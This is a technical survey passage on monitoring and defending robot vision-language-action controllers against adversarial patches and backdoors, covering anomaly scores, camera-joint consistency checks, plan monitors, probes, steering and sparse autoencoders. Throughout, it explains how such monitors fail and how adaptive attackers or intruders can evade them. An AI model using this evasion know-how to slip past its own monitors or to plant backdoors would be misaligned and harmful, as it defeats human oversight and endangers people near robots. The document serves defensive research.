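Random network distillation (RND) measures how unfamiliar an observation is by comparing two networks. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change, so its outputs are meaningless but consistent. The defender trains a predictor network $f_\theta$ to reproduce those outputs on normal recordings. The score for an observation $o$ is the remaining difference,

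$$s(o) = \lVert f_\theta(o) - g(o) \rVert .$$

The predictor has learned to match the target's output only on familiar observations, so the two outputs usually differ more when something strange appears in front of the camera.

LogpZO measures unfamiliarity differently. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train a network to turn observations from successful rollouts into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. This is roughly the reverse of what π0.5's action head does when it turns noise into movements. If $Z$ is the noise that results from a new observation, its log-probability is

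$$\log p(Z) = c - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Z \rVert^2 ,$$

where $c$ is a constant. A familiar observation should produce noise of ordinary size, so the detector uses $\lVert Z \rVert^2$ as its score. The researchers compared LogpZO with eight other scores in simulation and on real robots, and reported that it detected failures best.

Both scores have trouble with situations that are new but harmless. In one of the researchers' tests on a real robot, the robot had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. The towel was unusual, but the robot could still complete the task.

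Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) try to solve this problem with FIPER. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, they argue that a robot about to fail usually shows two signs: unfamiliar observations and uncertainty about what to do next. FIPER raises an alarm only if both persist for a short period. It detects unfamiliar observations by applying RND to the output of the controller's own vision encoder instead of the raw image. This makes the RND score more sensitive to changes that affect the controller and lets the defender train RND on fewer recordings, but the defender needs access to the encoder.

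To measure uncertainty, FIPER asks the controller for many movement sequences from the same observation and checks how scattered they are. Variance would be a poor measure, because a robot can have two equally good ways around an obstacle. Suppose eight proposed movements end up 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, four on each side. Their variance is 100 cm². Eight movements spread evenly between 14 cm left and 14 cm right have a lower variance, 84 cm², although the controller seems to have no clear plan at all. FIPER therefore sorts the movements into bins and computes their entropy,

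$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of movements in bin $i$. The entropy is 1 bit for the two clear options and 3 bits for the eight scattered ones. FIPER adds up the entropy over all the steps in a chunk.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER in five simulated and real environments. They reported that it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods, and less often flagged unfamiliar but harmless situations as failures.

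Researchers developed RND to encourage exploration in machine learning, and LogpZO and FIPER to predict accidental failures. None of the three was designed to detect an adversary. A patch that makes the arm flail might well raise both of FIPER's scores. But a patch or backdoor that makes the controller confidently choose the wrong movement could leave the entropy low, and FIPER would then raise no alarm, however strange the image was. Because FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, an attacker who knows this needs to keep only one of them low. In *TMT*'s tests of adapted versions of RND, LogpZO and FIPER on simulated backdoors, the detectors missed most attacks on tasks absent from their recordings of normal operation, but did much better once the recordings covered every task.

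### Whether the camera and the joints agree

A robot also has sensors in its joints, and a printed pattern can't change their readings. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* uses these proprioceptive readings, which measure the robot's own position, to check how the controller's vision encoder represents the image.

From the joint angles, the shape of the arm and the camera's known position, the detector calculates which parts of the image should show the wrist, palm and gripper. It then examines the vision encoder's features for each part of the image. The researchers had already computed, from 1,000 training images per LIBERO group, what these features typically look like for the robot and for the background. The detector compares each part with both and assigns it a weight $\pi_k$, which is largest where the features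 look most like a robot. The weights add up to one. The score is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}\,,$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from part $k$ to the nearest place where the robot should be. If all the weight lies on the real gripper, the score is zero. If a fifth of it lies on a sticker ten squares away, the score rises to $\sqrt{0.2 \times 100}$, or about 4.5.

The researchers chose this check because patches that work across many tasks tend to disrupt the controller's representation of the robot. The UADA patch produced robot-like features where there was only a sticker, which fits Wang and colleagues' earlier suspicion about patches that resemble robot joints. VLA-Hijack instead suppressed the features of the real arm.

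In simulation, the consistency check's average AUC was at least 0.99 for all seven kinds of patch on OpenVLA and between 0.986 and 0.998 for three kinds on π0. Much of this would have been possible without the joint readings. A simpler detector, which only measures how far an image's features are from those of normal images, scored between 0.94 and 0.99 for patches on OpenVLA and almost exactly 1 on π0. The joint readings helped much more when the researchers added a second robot arm, which looks quite natural but is in the wrong place. The simpler detector's AUC was then 0.78 on OpenVLA and 0.71 on π0, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 for the consistency check.

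The researchers set the threshold without any examples of attacks. They pasted random-noise patches into normal images and chose a threshold that raised alarms on fewer than 5% of these patched images. The check then detected 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of normal images. These rates are per image, so a normal 200-step OpenVLA rollout would average more than three false alarms, although they might be concentrated in a few rollouts.

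False alarms do little harm here because an alarm doesn't stop the robot. The defence finds the parts of the image that contribute most to the mismatch and makes the vision encoder ignore them one by one, until the mismatch score falls below the threshold or the defence reaches a limit. OpenVLA's average success rate without an attack was 68% with or without the defence. Under the various attacks, its success rate was below 5% without the defence and between 60% and 65% with it. For π0 under VLA-Hijack, the defence raised the success rate from 21% to 89%.

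The researchers also had a real WidowX arm put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence switched on, the detector caught the attack in all 20 trials and the arm completed the task in 16. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one patch and one task, and the researchers give no false-alarm rate for the real arm.

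The defence was also tested against adaptive attackers, who know how it works and design their attacks to evade it. Their patches could escape detection only when they were about as harmless as random noise. The test covered only variants of a single attack on OpenVLA, in one group of LIBERO tasks, so a cleverer attacker might do better.

Bumping the camera can set off the same alarm. Turning the simulated camera by five degrees gave an AUC of about 0.95 for telling the new view from the old. A bumped camera isn't an attack, but an owner would probably want to know about it, since it can also make the robot fail. A more serious problem is that the check can miss attacks. The researchers acknowledge that an attack can change how the controller perceives an object, such as the cup, without affecting how it perceives the arm. An intruder who controls the robot's computer could also falsify the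 joint readings.

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks for agreement over time. If the joints have moved and the controller has just ordered a movement to the left, the gripper should also have moved left in the images. ActFovea predicts where the gripper should appear and which way it should be moving, then compares this prediction with the images. It also checks for old timestamps, repeated images and movements that don't match the joint readings. It combines these comparisons into a risk score between 0 and 1, smoothed so that one odd image has less effect. Because ActFovea uses only the controller's inputs and outputs, it would also work for an owner who rents the controller from a cloud service.

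When the risk is high, ActFovea tries to identify the fault and sends corrected images to the controller. It then checks the proposed movements before the arm carries them out. The table shows π0's simulated success rates with ActFovea and with two simpler remedies, each based on 2,000 rollouts.

| Method | No disturbance | Pattern over the image | Delayed images | Drifting movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
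| π0 alone | 93.0% | 49.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| ActFovea | 93.8% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| Shorter chunks | 91.7% | 32.4% | 70.7% | 89.9% |
| Pausing when images seem old | 93.1% | 48.5% | 0.0% | 84.9% |

Shorter chunks worked almost as well as ActFovea against drifting movements, but made the other two problems worse. The pausing method never resumed when the images were permanently three frames late.

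The large gain against the overlaid pattern depends on favourable conditions. The pattern was partly transparent and appeared only after the rollout had begun, so ActFovea could use an earlier clean image to work out what was underneath. With an opaque sticker present from the start, it would have no clean image to use and could not see any of the scene underneath. Without the repaired images, success with the pattern fell to 16%, well below the 49.3% that π0 achieved with no safeguard.

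The researchers also froze the camera image while the arm kept moving. ActFovea stopped the arm in all 2,000 rollouts, after two more steps on average, whereas a version without the stopping procedure continued for about 259 steps. But a frozen image is fairly easy to recognise, and the researchers didn't test a replayed video of a moving arm. They also fixed all four disturbances in advance and didn't optimise them to evade ActFovea.

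### Checking the robot's stated plan

Some controllers, such as π0.5, write a plan before they move, and a defender can check that plan too. Writing a plan might also make the controller harder to fool. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, July 2026) tested both ideas by comparing three controllers. OpenVLA-OFT turns images directly into movements. DeepThinkVLA first writes out its reasoning. RD-VLA reasons without words, by passing its internal activity through the same layers 12 times.

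The researchers ran 600 LIBERO rollouts for each controller under each condition. They added random noise to the images, then applied an attack that uses the controller's weights to calculate small changes to the whole image. The weak version takes one step and the strong version takes ten. Neither changes any colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT (no reasoning) | DeepThinkVLA (written reasoning) | RD-VLA (hidden reasoning) |
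|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Strong random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| One-step attack | 83.5% | 55.8% | Not directly tested |
| Ten-step attack | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

Written reasoning appears to help under the strong attack, but under the weak one the model that uses it did worse. To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers made DeepThinkVLA skip it. Under random noise, it succeeded 91.2% of the time without reasoning and 92.7% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. They didn't repeat this comparison under the strong attack, so nobody knows how much the reasoning contributed to the 49.8%. DeepThinkVLA also differs from OpenVLA-OFT in size, underlying language model and training.

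RD-VLA's result has a similar problem, since RD-VLA is by far the smallest of the three models. The researchers did rule out the explanation that every pass through the loop magnified the disturbance a little. If it had, the effect on the movements should have roughly doubled between 8 and 12 passes, but it grew by only 0.5%. The success rate under the strong attack was zero with 4, 8 or 12 passes. They suspect the weakness lies in the vision encoder and in the state the loop settles into. Because only one model of each kind was tested, and only in simulation, the results are evidence about these three models more than about kinds of reasoning.

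The researchers then tested whether a monitor could use DeepThinkVLA's written plan to detect attacks. Their "plan-action consistency" check gives half its weight to whether the plan names the same object as the owner's instruction. The rest depends on the stated direction, the gripper and whether the text is well formed. When an attacker replaced the object in the plan with another, the check's AUC was 0.996. Against an adaptive attacker, it fell to 0.493, which is no better than guessing. The check flagged 98.9% of the simpler attacks but only 5.5% of the adaptive ones, about the same as its 6.3% false-alarm rate. Both attacks reduced task success by about eight percentage points.

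That small reduction is a reason to doubt the value of the plan. DeepThinkVLA still completed 87% of tasks when its plan named the wrong object, and 95.5% when the plan's words were in random order. Its movements evidently depend only loosely on what it writes, so even a perfect check of the text would reveal little about what the arm will do.

In these tests, the attacker tampered with the plan directly. Attacks through the camera defeated the check without being adapted to evade it, with its AUCs between 0.46 and 0.69. Trinh and colleagues explain that a misleading image affects both the plan and the movement, so the two can still agree.

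The researchers also combined the check with a score for unusual movements and stopped the robot whenever the total was too high. Under the strong image attack, giving both parts equal weight reduced DeepThinkVLA's success from 49.8% to 42.2%. No mixture of the two raised success above the undefended level, and the researchers acknowledge that none could have, because their monitor can stop a rollout but can't make a failing one succeed.

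The alarm rates are more informative. The combined monitor flagged 27.7% of attacked rollouts and 8.5% of normal ones, so it had some ability to detect the attack. The plan check alone barely distinguished the two, flagging 4.2% of attacked rollouts and 3.7% of normal ones. The score for unusual movements flagged every attacked rollout of RD-VLA, but the robot failed in all of them, so stopping it would not have prevented any successes.

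The study also shows that a badly chosen threshold can make one monitor look much better than another. With one such threshold, the combined monitor appeared to beat the plan check by 24.6 percentage points. But the plan check was stopping 40% to 67% of normal rollouts, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers set both monitors to similar false-alarm rates.

### Wrong goals and harmless surprises

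Even a perfect measure of unusualness would not be a measure of attack. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an observation $x$ comes from an attack are

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid x)}{P(\text{normal} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{attack})}{p(x \mid \text{normal})} \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{normal})} .$$

An anomaly score rises when $p(x \mid \text{normal})$ is low, but it does not include an estimate of $p(x \mid \text{attack})$. For example, a green towel raises the score because it is rare in the normal recordings, but it is probably just as rare in attacks, so its appearance is hardly evidence of one.

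Missing an attack is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Suppose a resident asks the kitchen arm for a mug of tea, and a backdoor makes it put a plastic bowl on the hob instead. If the arm often handles bowls and sometimes puts pans on the hob, each image and movement may look familiar. The camera images and joint readings match on the arm's position. The controller isn't uncertain, so the entropy FIPER measures stays low. A written plan would reveal the attack if it mentioned the bowl, but it could equally mention the tea. The GoBA backdoor poses the same problem.

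A defender could instead judge the robot's behaviour against what is normal for the instruction it was given. Putting a bowl on the hob, for example, is unusual after a request for tea. This approach requires recordings of normal behaviour for each kind of request, and a monitor that can recognise the same request in different words. The monitor would also have to handle requests that nobody has made before, which a robot that takes spoken instructions will receive all the time.

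Collecting more varied recordings reduces false alarms, but it also widens the range of behaviour the detector accepts as normal, which makes an attack easier to hide. The recordings can be contaminated too. If someone had already stuck a pattern beside the stove when the residence recorded its normal rollouts, the detector would learn to treat the pattern and the arm's response to it as normal.

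## What interpretability tools show inside a robot controller

If a monitor could read from the controller's internal activity which object the kitchen arm was about to pick up, it could catch the backdoor that sends the arm to a plastic bowl instead of the tea. Researchers mostly use four tools to study this activity. Attention maps show which parts of the input a network draws on. Researchers use linear probes and sparse autoencoders to look for particular information in the activity, and they use steering to change the activity and test whether that information affects the robot's behaviour.

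### Attention maps

In each layer of the language model, the network computes how much information a token takes from each of the others. The receiving token has a list of numbers $q$ (its query), and every token $j$ has a list $k_j$ (its key). The share taken from token $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}\,,$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. Suppose the exponents for three parts of the camera image, showing the cup, the sink and the wall, are 2, 1 and 0. The shares are then 67%, 24% and 9%. An attention map colours each part of the image by its share, so the cup would be the brightest.

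An attention map takes little extra computation, because the network already computes each token's share of attention. But a share measures only how much weight a token got, not what information it carried or how later layers used that information. A large model also computes many sets of shares in every layer, so someone has to choose which ones to display or average. The patch by Lu, Yu and colleagues worked almost as well when they didn't design it to attract attention, which is a good reason not to rely on the map alone. Attackers also use attention maps to choose which parts of an image to disturb.

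### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts one property from a layer's numbers $x$:

$$\hat{\xi} = w^{\top}x + b .$$

To train the probe, researchers run the controller on recordings for which they know the true value, such as the gripper's height. They then choose $w$ and $b$ to make the prediction errors small, without changing the controller. Finally, they test the probe on recordings they didn't use for training.

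In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained probes on OpenVLA, π0, π0-fast and π0.5. They scored the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. The probes predicted the position of the robot's hand with an $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00, and its orientation with an $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.99. They predicted the controller's next movement less accurately, and those scores were about a third lower on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots, than on LIBERO.

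The high scores for position are of limited use to a defender, who could get the same information from the joint sensors. All of these models except OpenVLA can receive joint readings as input, so the probe may partly recover a number the controller had just been given. Knowing the controller's goal would be more valuable.

Grant and colleagues came closer to this by training probes to recognise the kind of instruction a controller had received, such as a correct one, an empty one or one telling it not to do the task. The probes were right more than 99% of the time in every model that takes instructions, but the robots often behaved the same way whatever the instruction. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts. A monitor with such a probe could therefore correctly report that the owner had told the robot not to do a task while the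 robot was still doing it.

This example shows that a property can be readable, meaning that a probe can recover it, without being causal, meaning that changing it changes what the robot does. The instruction mattered in other cases. Without one, π0.5 completed less than 6% of the Goal tasks, in which the same scene allows several tasks, and SmolVLA failed all 500 rollouts of the Object tasks. A defender would therefore have to test, for each model and kind of task, whether a property is causal.

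### Steering

Researchers usually run this test by steering: changing the controller's internal activity while it is running and watching how the robot's behaviour changes.

Suppose a layer contains only two numbers, $x = (5, 5)$, and a probe with $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = 0$ predicts how high the arm will lift a mug. The reading is $2\times5 + 1\times5 = 15$ cm. To subtract the feature completely, we divide the reading by $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ and remove that many copies of $w$:

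$$(5,5) - 3\,(2,1) = (-1,2).$$

The reading is now $2\times(-1) + 1\times2 = 0$. If we only want to keep the lift at or below 10 cm, removing one copy is enough. This gives $(3, 4)$, which reads exactly 10. In general, the smallest change that brings a reading $\hat{\xi}$ down to a limit $\xi_{\max}$ is

$$u = \frac{\xi_{\max}-\hat{\xi}}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\;w .$$

Neither change affects information stored at right angles to $w$. For example, $-x_1 + 2x_2$ stays at 5. But if $x_1$ alone represented the arm's speed, limiting the lift would also reduce the speed from 5 to 3. Real layers have far more numbers (2,048 per token in π0.5's language model), and nobody knows in advance which properties overlap.

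The formula guarantees only the probe's new reading, so researchers need rollouts to check whether the arm moves accordingly. Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 this way, which added about 1% to the computing time. The table shows how often the robot behaved as intended in 100 simulated rollouts per method for the wine bottle task and 50 real rollouts for each of the other tasks.

| Task | Desired choice | No steering | Reworded instruction | Steering |
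|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a wine bottle (simulated) | Grasp the base, not the top | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Pick up a mug of coffee (real) | Grasp the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Pick something for a blender (real) | Banana, not metal fork | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick a bowl for an oven (real) | Glass, not plastic | 48% | 62% | 100% |

These large effects are good evidence that the activity the probes read also influences the robot's choices. The two perfect scores need some caution, because fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%, and the researchers had fitted the probes to 50 unsteered rollouts of the same task. They do not claim that the method guarantees safety, and they tested only which object the robot picked up, not whether it finished the job.

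In another test, steering limited how high the simulated arm lifted objects. Cutting off any commanded movement that went too far also worked, and it requires no access to the network. Steering is more promising for properties such as the choice of object, which an engineer can't express as a limit in centimetres.

### Finding directions through words

Probes need labelled recordings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for them by using the model's vocabulary. Part of each layer adds up a set of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. The researchers checked which words each vector made most likely, grouped vectors whose words suggested an idea such as "slow" or "up", and set all the multipliers in a group to a chosen value.

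In simulation, researchers steered OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO Long tasks. The robot's hand moved 28% farther on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from almost none to large depending on the settings. The result is surprising because nobody had given the model a description in words of what its movement tokens meant.

The evidence from a real UR5 arm is more limited. The arm carried a toy penguin to a basket ten times with each setting. Steering towards "low" kept the arm lower, but steering towards "high" made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the steered movements were computed but not performed. That test therefore shows that steering changed the controller's output, but not whether a steered arm would complete the task more slowly.

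Häon and colleagues warn that the meaning of a vector can shift between models, tasks and moments, so one that means "up" in one task may have a different effect in another. Buurmeijer and colleagues' comparison supports this concern. The word-based method reduced the rate of the desired grasp on the wine bottle from 28% to 3%, but raised the rate of choosing the glass bowl from 48% to 94%. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but the uneven results are still a reason for caution about relying on a word as a label.

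### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and word lists both require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces a list of candidate features from the activity itself. In a common version,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z = \sum_i z_i\, d_i ,$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to the original activity $x$. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to specialise. The number $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction. A person then looks at the moments when a feature is strongest and guesses what it represents.

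Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5. They classed the large majority of the features as memorised, meaning that they belonged to particular training demonstrations. General features responded to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many different recordings. Strengthening these general features changed the simulated robot's behaviour in ways that fitted their apparent meanings, and this worked across tasks. According to Grant and colleagues, Swann's team also used SAE features to influence which object a real robot chose when it had no instruction.

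A defender might find a feature that seems to mean "grasping a bowl" but responds only to a few recordings of bowls, and it might not activate in a different kitchen. Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation, while larger and more varied datasets produced more general features. This is a problem for owners who adapt a model using a few dozen recordings of their own robot.

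The labels are also uncertain. Swann and colleagues labelled a random sample of features by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier used simple statistics, such as the share of recordings in which a feature appears and how long it stays active. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) extends this approach to more models, also using a classifier trained on human-checked labels. Such a classifier saves a lot of work, but it can repeat a mistake in the sample across thousands of features.

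### Testing single features

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, wanted to choose features without labelling each one. They used the path of the robot's hand to find key moments, such as approaching, grasping and releasing an object, and looked for SAE features whose strength changed at those moments. They then changed the activity $h$ by multiplying one feature's strength by a factor $\alpha$:

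$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\, z_i\, d_i .$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 1 leaves it unchanged. The table shows success rates on LIBERO, averaged over several features that the researchers removed one at a time. The ranges cover four layers. The action expert is the part of π0.5 that produces the movements.

| Part of the controller | Nothing removed | Event-linked feature removed | Random feature removed |
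|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 69% |
| π0.5, language model | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, the key moments evidently helped identify features that matter. In π0.5's language model, removing any single feature made little difference, perhaps because several features carry the same information. Grant and colleagues found similar redundancy. Depending on the model, removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried. An alarm that monitors only one feature might therefore miss information that the controller also stores elsewhere.

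The collapse in the action expert reveals little about what the features mean, because removing features that were very active, whether or not they changed at key moments, was at least as damaging. The event-linked features also mattered about as much for other tasks as for the ones in which the researchers found them.

Amplifying a feature had more specific effects. Turning up one feature in the action expert to 1.5 times its normal strength made the simulated arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and amplifying another added 7.2 cm to the lift on a different task. All 50 rollouts succeeded. However, the researchers had picked the first feature at random, so they hadn't needed their ranking to find it.

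Jin and colleagues also tested a real Mobile ALOHA arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Weakening selected features in the last layer of the action expert left the hand farther from the chips it was instructed to approach. The team couldn't reliably control which colour it approached. They tried only a limited range of strengths because larger changes might have caused dangerous movements.

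### What an SAE leaves out

An SAE never reproduces a model's activity exactly, and the missing part can determine whether the robot completes its task. Jin and colleagues replaced the activity in OpenVLA with the SAE's reconstruction, one layer at a time. In three earlier layers, the reconstruction captured between 91% and 99.9% of the variation, yet the success rate fell from 68% to almost zero. In the last layer, it fell to 35%. A small error can push one of OpenVLA's movement values into the wrong bin, and such errors build up over a rollout. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, still completed at least 95% of tasks with the reconstruction in any layer they tested.

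A defender who reads only the SAE's features would not see this missing part. The missing part can determine whether OpenVLA succeeds or fails, so an attack could in principle work by altering it while leaving the features almost unchanged.

SAEs may also divide information awkwardly. A hand's position has three dimensions, but each SAE feature is a single direction, so an SAE may need many features to represent different parts of the same space. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier steering attempts as often inconsistent, off-target or weak, and proposes features that each contain several numbers.

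In the paper's experiments on MolmoAct2, another VLA, the researchers tried to redirect the arm's predicted reach from the named object to a different one. Doing this by changing visual information took about 20 of the new features or 36 ordinary SAE features. But each new feature contains three numbers, so the difference partly reflects how features are counted, and the SAE features reproduced more of the desired effect (97% compared with 85%). The new features performed better in other comparisons, including how well a single feature predicted the robot's state.

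The same study used a feature to trace a behaviour back to its training data. Hiding about 1.4% of the fine-tuning tokens stopped the robot from recovering after a failed attempt. A similar method might help a developer find the recordings behind a suspicious behaviour, though this experiment didn't involve poisoned data.

### Overwriting the activity with a recording

Grant and colleagues steered controllers more drastically, by recording a controller's internal activity during one task and writing it over the activity during another. π0.5 then followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated rollouts, even though the camera showed a different scene. SmolVLA did so about half the time.

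The effect also appeared on a real UR10e arm, which performed the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It did so in none of 49 trials without the overwriting, and in one of 48 when the researchers added random activity of the same size. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its place in the recording, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air or whatever block was there.

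Grant and colleagues conclude that these controllers replay movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, which would explain why moving a basket by five centimetres can ruin a task. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers. They overwrote the last two layers of the action expert, just before the movement output, so it isn't surprising that the arm repeated the recorded movement. Without the overwriting, the same controller reached for the object in its new place.

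Another of their experiments is more relevant to a monitor that needs to know the robot's goal. In four of the five VLAs, they could make the robot choose the right goal without any instruction by editing the activity at the instruction's position. They infer that, in models with a separate action expert, the language model holds the goal and the expert holds the details of the movement. The language model is therefore probably the better place for a defender to look for the goal, but in π0.5 a classifier identified the goal from that part only 76% of the time, compared with 63% in the expert. At that accuracy, a monitor for the kitchen arm would misread the goal in about one of every four cases, which is too often for a useful alarm.

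### When someone is trying to mislead the tools

These studies examined ordinary scenes, and the researchers made all the changes to the model's internal activity. Someone who has broken into the robot's computer could use the same techniques. Steering a robot towards the metal fork is no harder than steering it towards the banana, and the arm's movements would probably still look competent. The weights file would still match the supplier's checksum, because steering changes the model's activity and not its weights. Checking the program that runs the model might reveal the tampering.

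An attacker without access to the computer could try to mislead a probe through the camera. A probe learns from normal recordings, and a patch in the camera's view can produce activity unlike any of them, so a probe that is accurate on those recordings may give a wrong reading during an attack. An attacker who knows the probe can also look for changes in activity that don't affect its reading. In the two-number example, changing the activity from $(5, 5)$ to $(3, 9)$ leaves the predicted lift at 15 cm, because $2\times3 + 1\times9$ is also 15. If the rest of the controller depends on the second number, the arm could still do something quite different.

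## Detecting attacks from the controller's internal activity

A monitor can detect attacks without knowing the robot's goal if the attacks leave some other mark on the controller's internal activity. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) looks for the marks of adversarial patches. Bera, presented in *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), looks for the marks of backdoors, as do TrustVLA and TMT. All four defences also try to repair the damage so the robot can continue its task.

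| Defence | Warning sign | Recordings needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and Suppress | A linear probe recognises a patch | Normal and attacked rollouts | Weaken one SAE feature |
| Bera | Part of the image looks unusual to the network and attracts attention in deep layers | Normal rollouts | Redraw that part |
| TrustVLA | The network's uncertainty becomes nearly uniform across the image | Normal rollouts | Redraw the region that causes the alarm |
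| TMT | Unfamiliar input tokens, or unexpected changes from one layer to the next | Normal rollouts, plus one earlier incident | Retrain the controller |

### Recognising a patch and weakening its effect

Horiba's team switched a UADA patch on and off during simulated rollouts to find SAE features that rose and fell with it, then chose the one that did so most consistently across ten rollouts. They also trained a linear probe to detect whether the patch was visible from the average activity in one layer. When the probe detects the patch, the defence weakens the feature in every token, much as Jin and colleagues did. In the main tests, it removed only 20% to 30% of the feature.

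In the main tests, the patch appeared three or ten times per rollout, for ten frames each time. With three appearances, the probe on π0.5 detected 82% of the patched frames and raised false alarms on 0.39% of the other frames. With ten, it detected 85% and raised false alarms on 0.71%. The lower rate amounts to about two false alarms in a 500-frame rollout, each of which only briefly weakens a feature.

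The repair was much less successful than the detection. The table shows success rates on LIBERO's Long tasks.

| Patch | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with defence | SmolVLA alone | SmolVLA with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 54.6% | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| Three appearances | 46.8% | 49.2% | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Ten appearances | 26.0% | 32.4% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| Always visible | 12.4% | 9.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

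Some of these gains are small enough to be chance. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ independent rollouts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} .$$

With 500 rollouts per setting, the standard error of the gain is about 2.9 percentage points for π0.5 with ten appearances. The gain of 6.4 points is about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in 40. With three appearances, the gain of 2.4 points is only about 0.8 standard errors, which is no real evidence of an improvement. Neither of SmolVLA's gains reaches one standard error. Comparing matching starting positions might give more precise results, but the published figures don't allow it.

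Better detection wouldn't solve the problem. When Horiba and colleagues gave the defence the exact times when the patch was visible, π0.5 succeeded in 29.2% of rollouts in which the patch appeared ten times, no better than when the defence relied on the probe. The chosen feature also seems to matter in normal operation, because weakening it all the time reduced π0.5's success rate without a patch from 54.4% to 35.2%.

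The same repair worked far better against an unoptimised picture of a robot gripper. When the picture appeared ten times, it reduced π0.5's success rate to 4.4%, and the repair raised it to 33.6%, a gain much too large to be chance. The researchers had trained a separate probe for the gripper picture, so the result doesn't show that one probe can handle both attacks. It also isn't clear why weakening a single feature helped so much more in this case.

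The probe for UADA patches flagged every patch of random noise, but only 6% of plain white patches and 2% of plain black ones. It has apparently learned to detect a kind of texture, which would be a poor guide to danger because a noisy patch can be fairly harmless and a plain one can trigger a backdoor.

The defence didn't help at all against a patch that was always visible, as the bottom row of the table shows. This is the most worrying result for an owner, because a sticker on a kitchen counter normally stays where it is. The check that compares the camera image with the joint readings restored most of OpenVLA's success against patches that stayed in view, but the two defences were tested on different controllers, so the results aren't directly comparable. π0.5 also ran without its wrist camera in these tests, which may have made it easier to disturb.

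*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) applies a similar method to harmful behaviour in general. It splits the controller's last hidden state into concepts, each weighted by how dangerous it is. If the weighted total passes a threshold, the method weakens the riskiest concepts and lets the task continue.

### Finding the trigger by its features and attention

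Bera starts from an observation by Li, Fu and colleagues, who compared attention maps with and without a backdoor's trigger in view. The maps looked much the same in the early layers, but in the deeper layers attention moved from the objects in the task to the trigger. This could explain why a backdoored controller works normally until the trigger appears.

Since attention alone would be a poor alarm, Bera also measures how unusual each part of the image is to the network. It gives part $j$ the score

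$$s_j = (b_j-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(b_j-\mu),$$

where $b_j$ is the list of features for that part. The average $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the features normally vary, come from successful rollouts without a trigger. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with variances of 1 and 25. A part that is 3 away from the average on the first feature scores $3^2/1 = 9$. One that is 10 away on the second scores only $10^2/25 = 4$, because that feature normally varies a lot.

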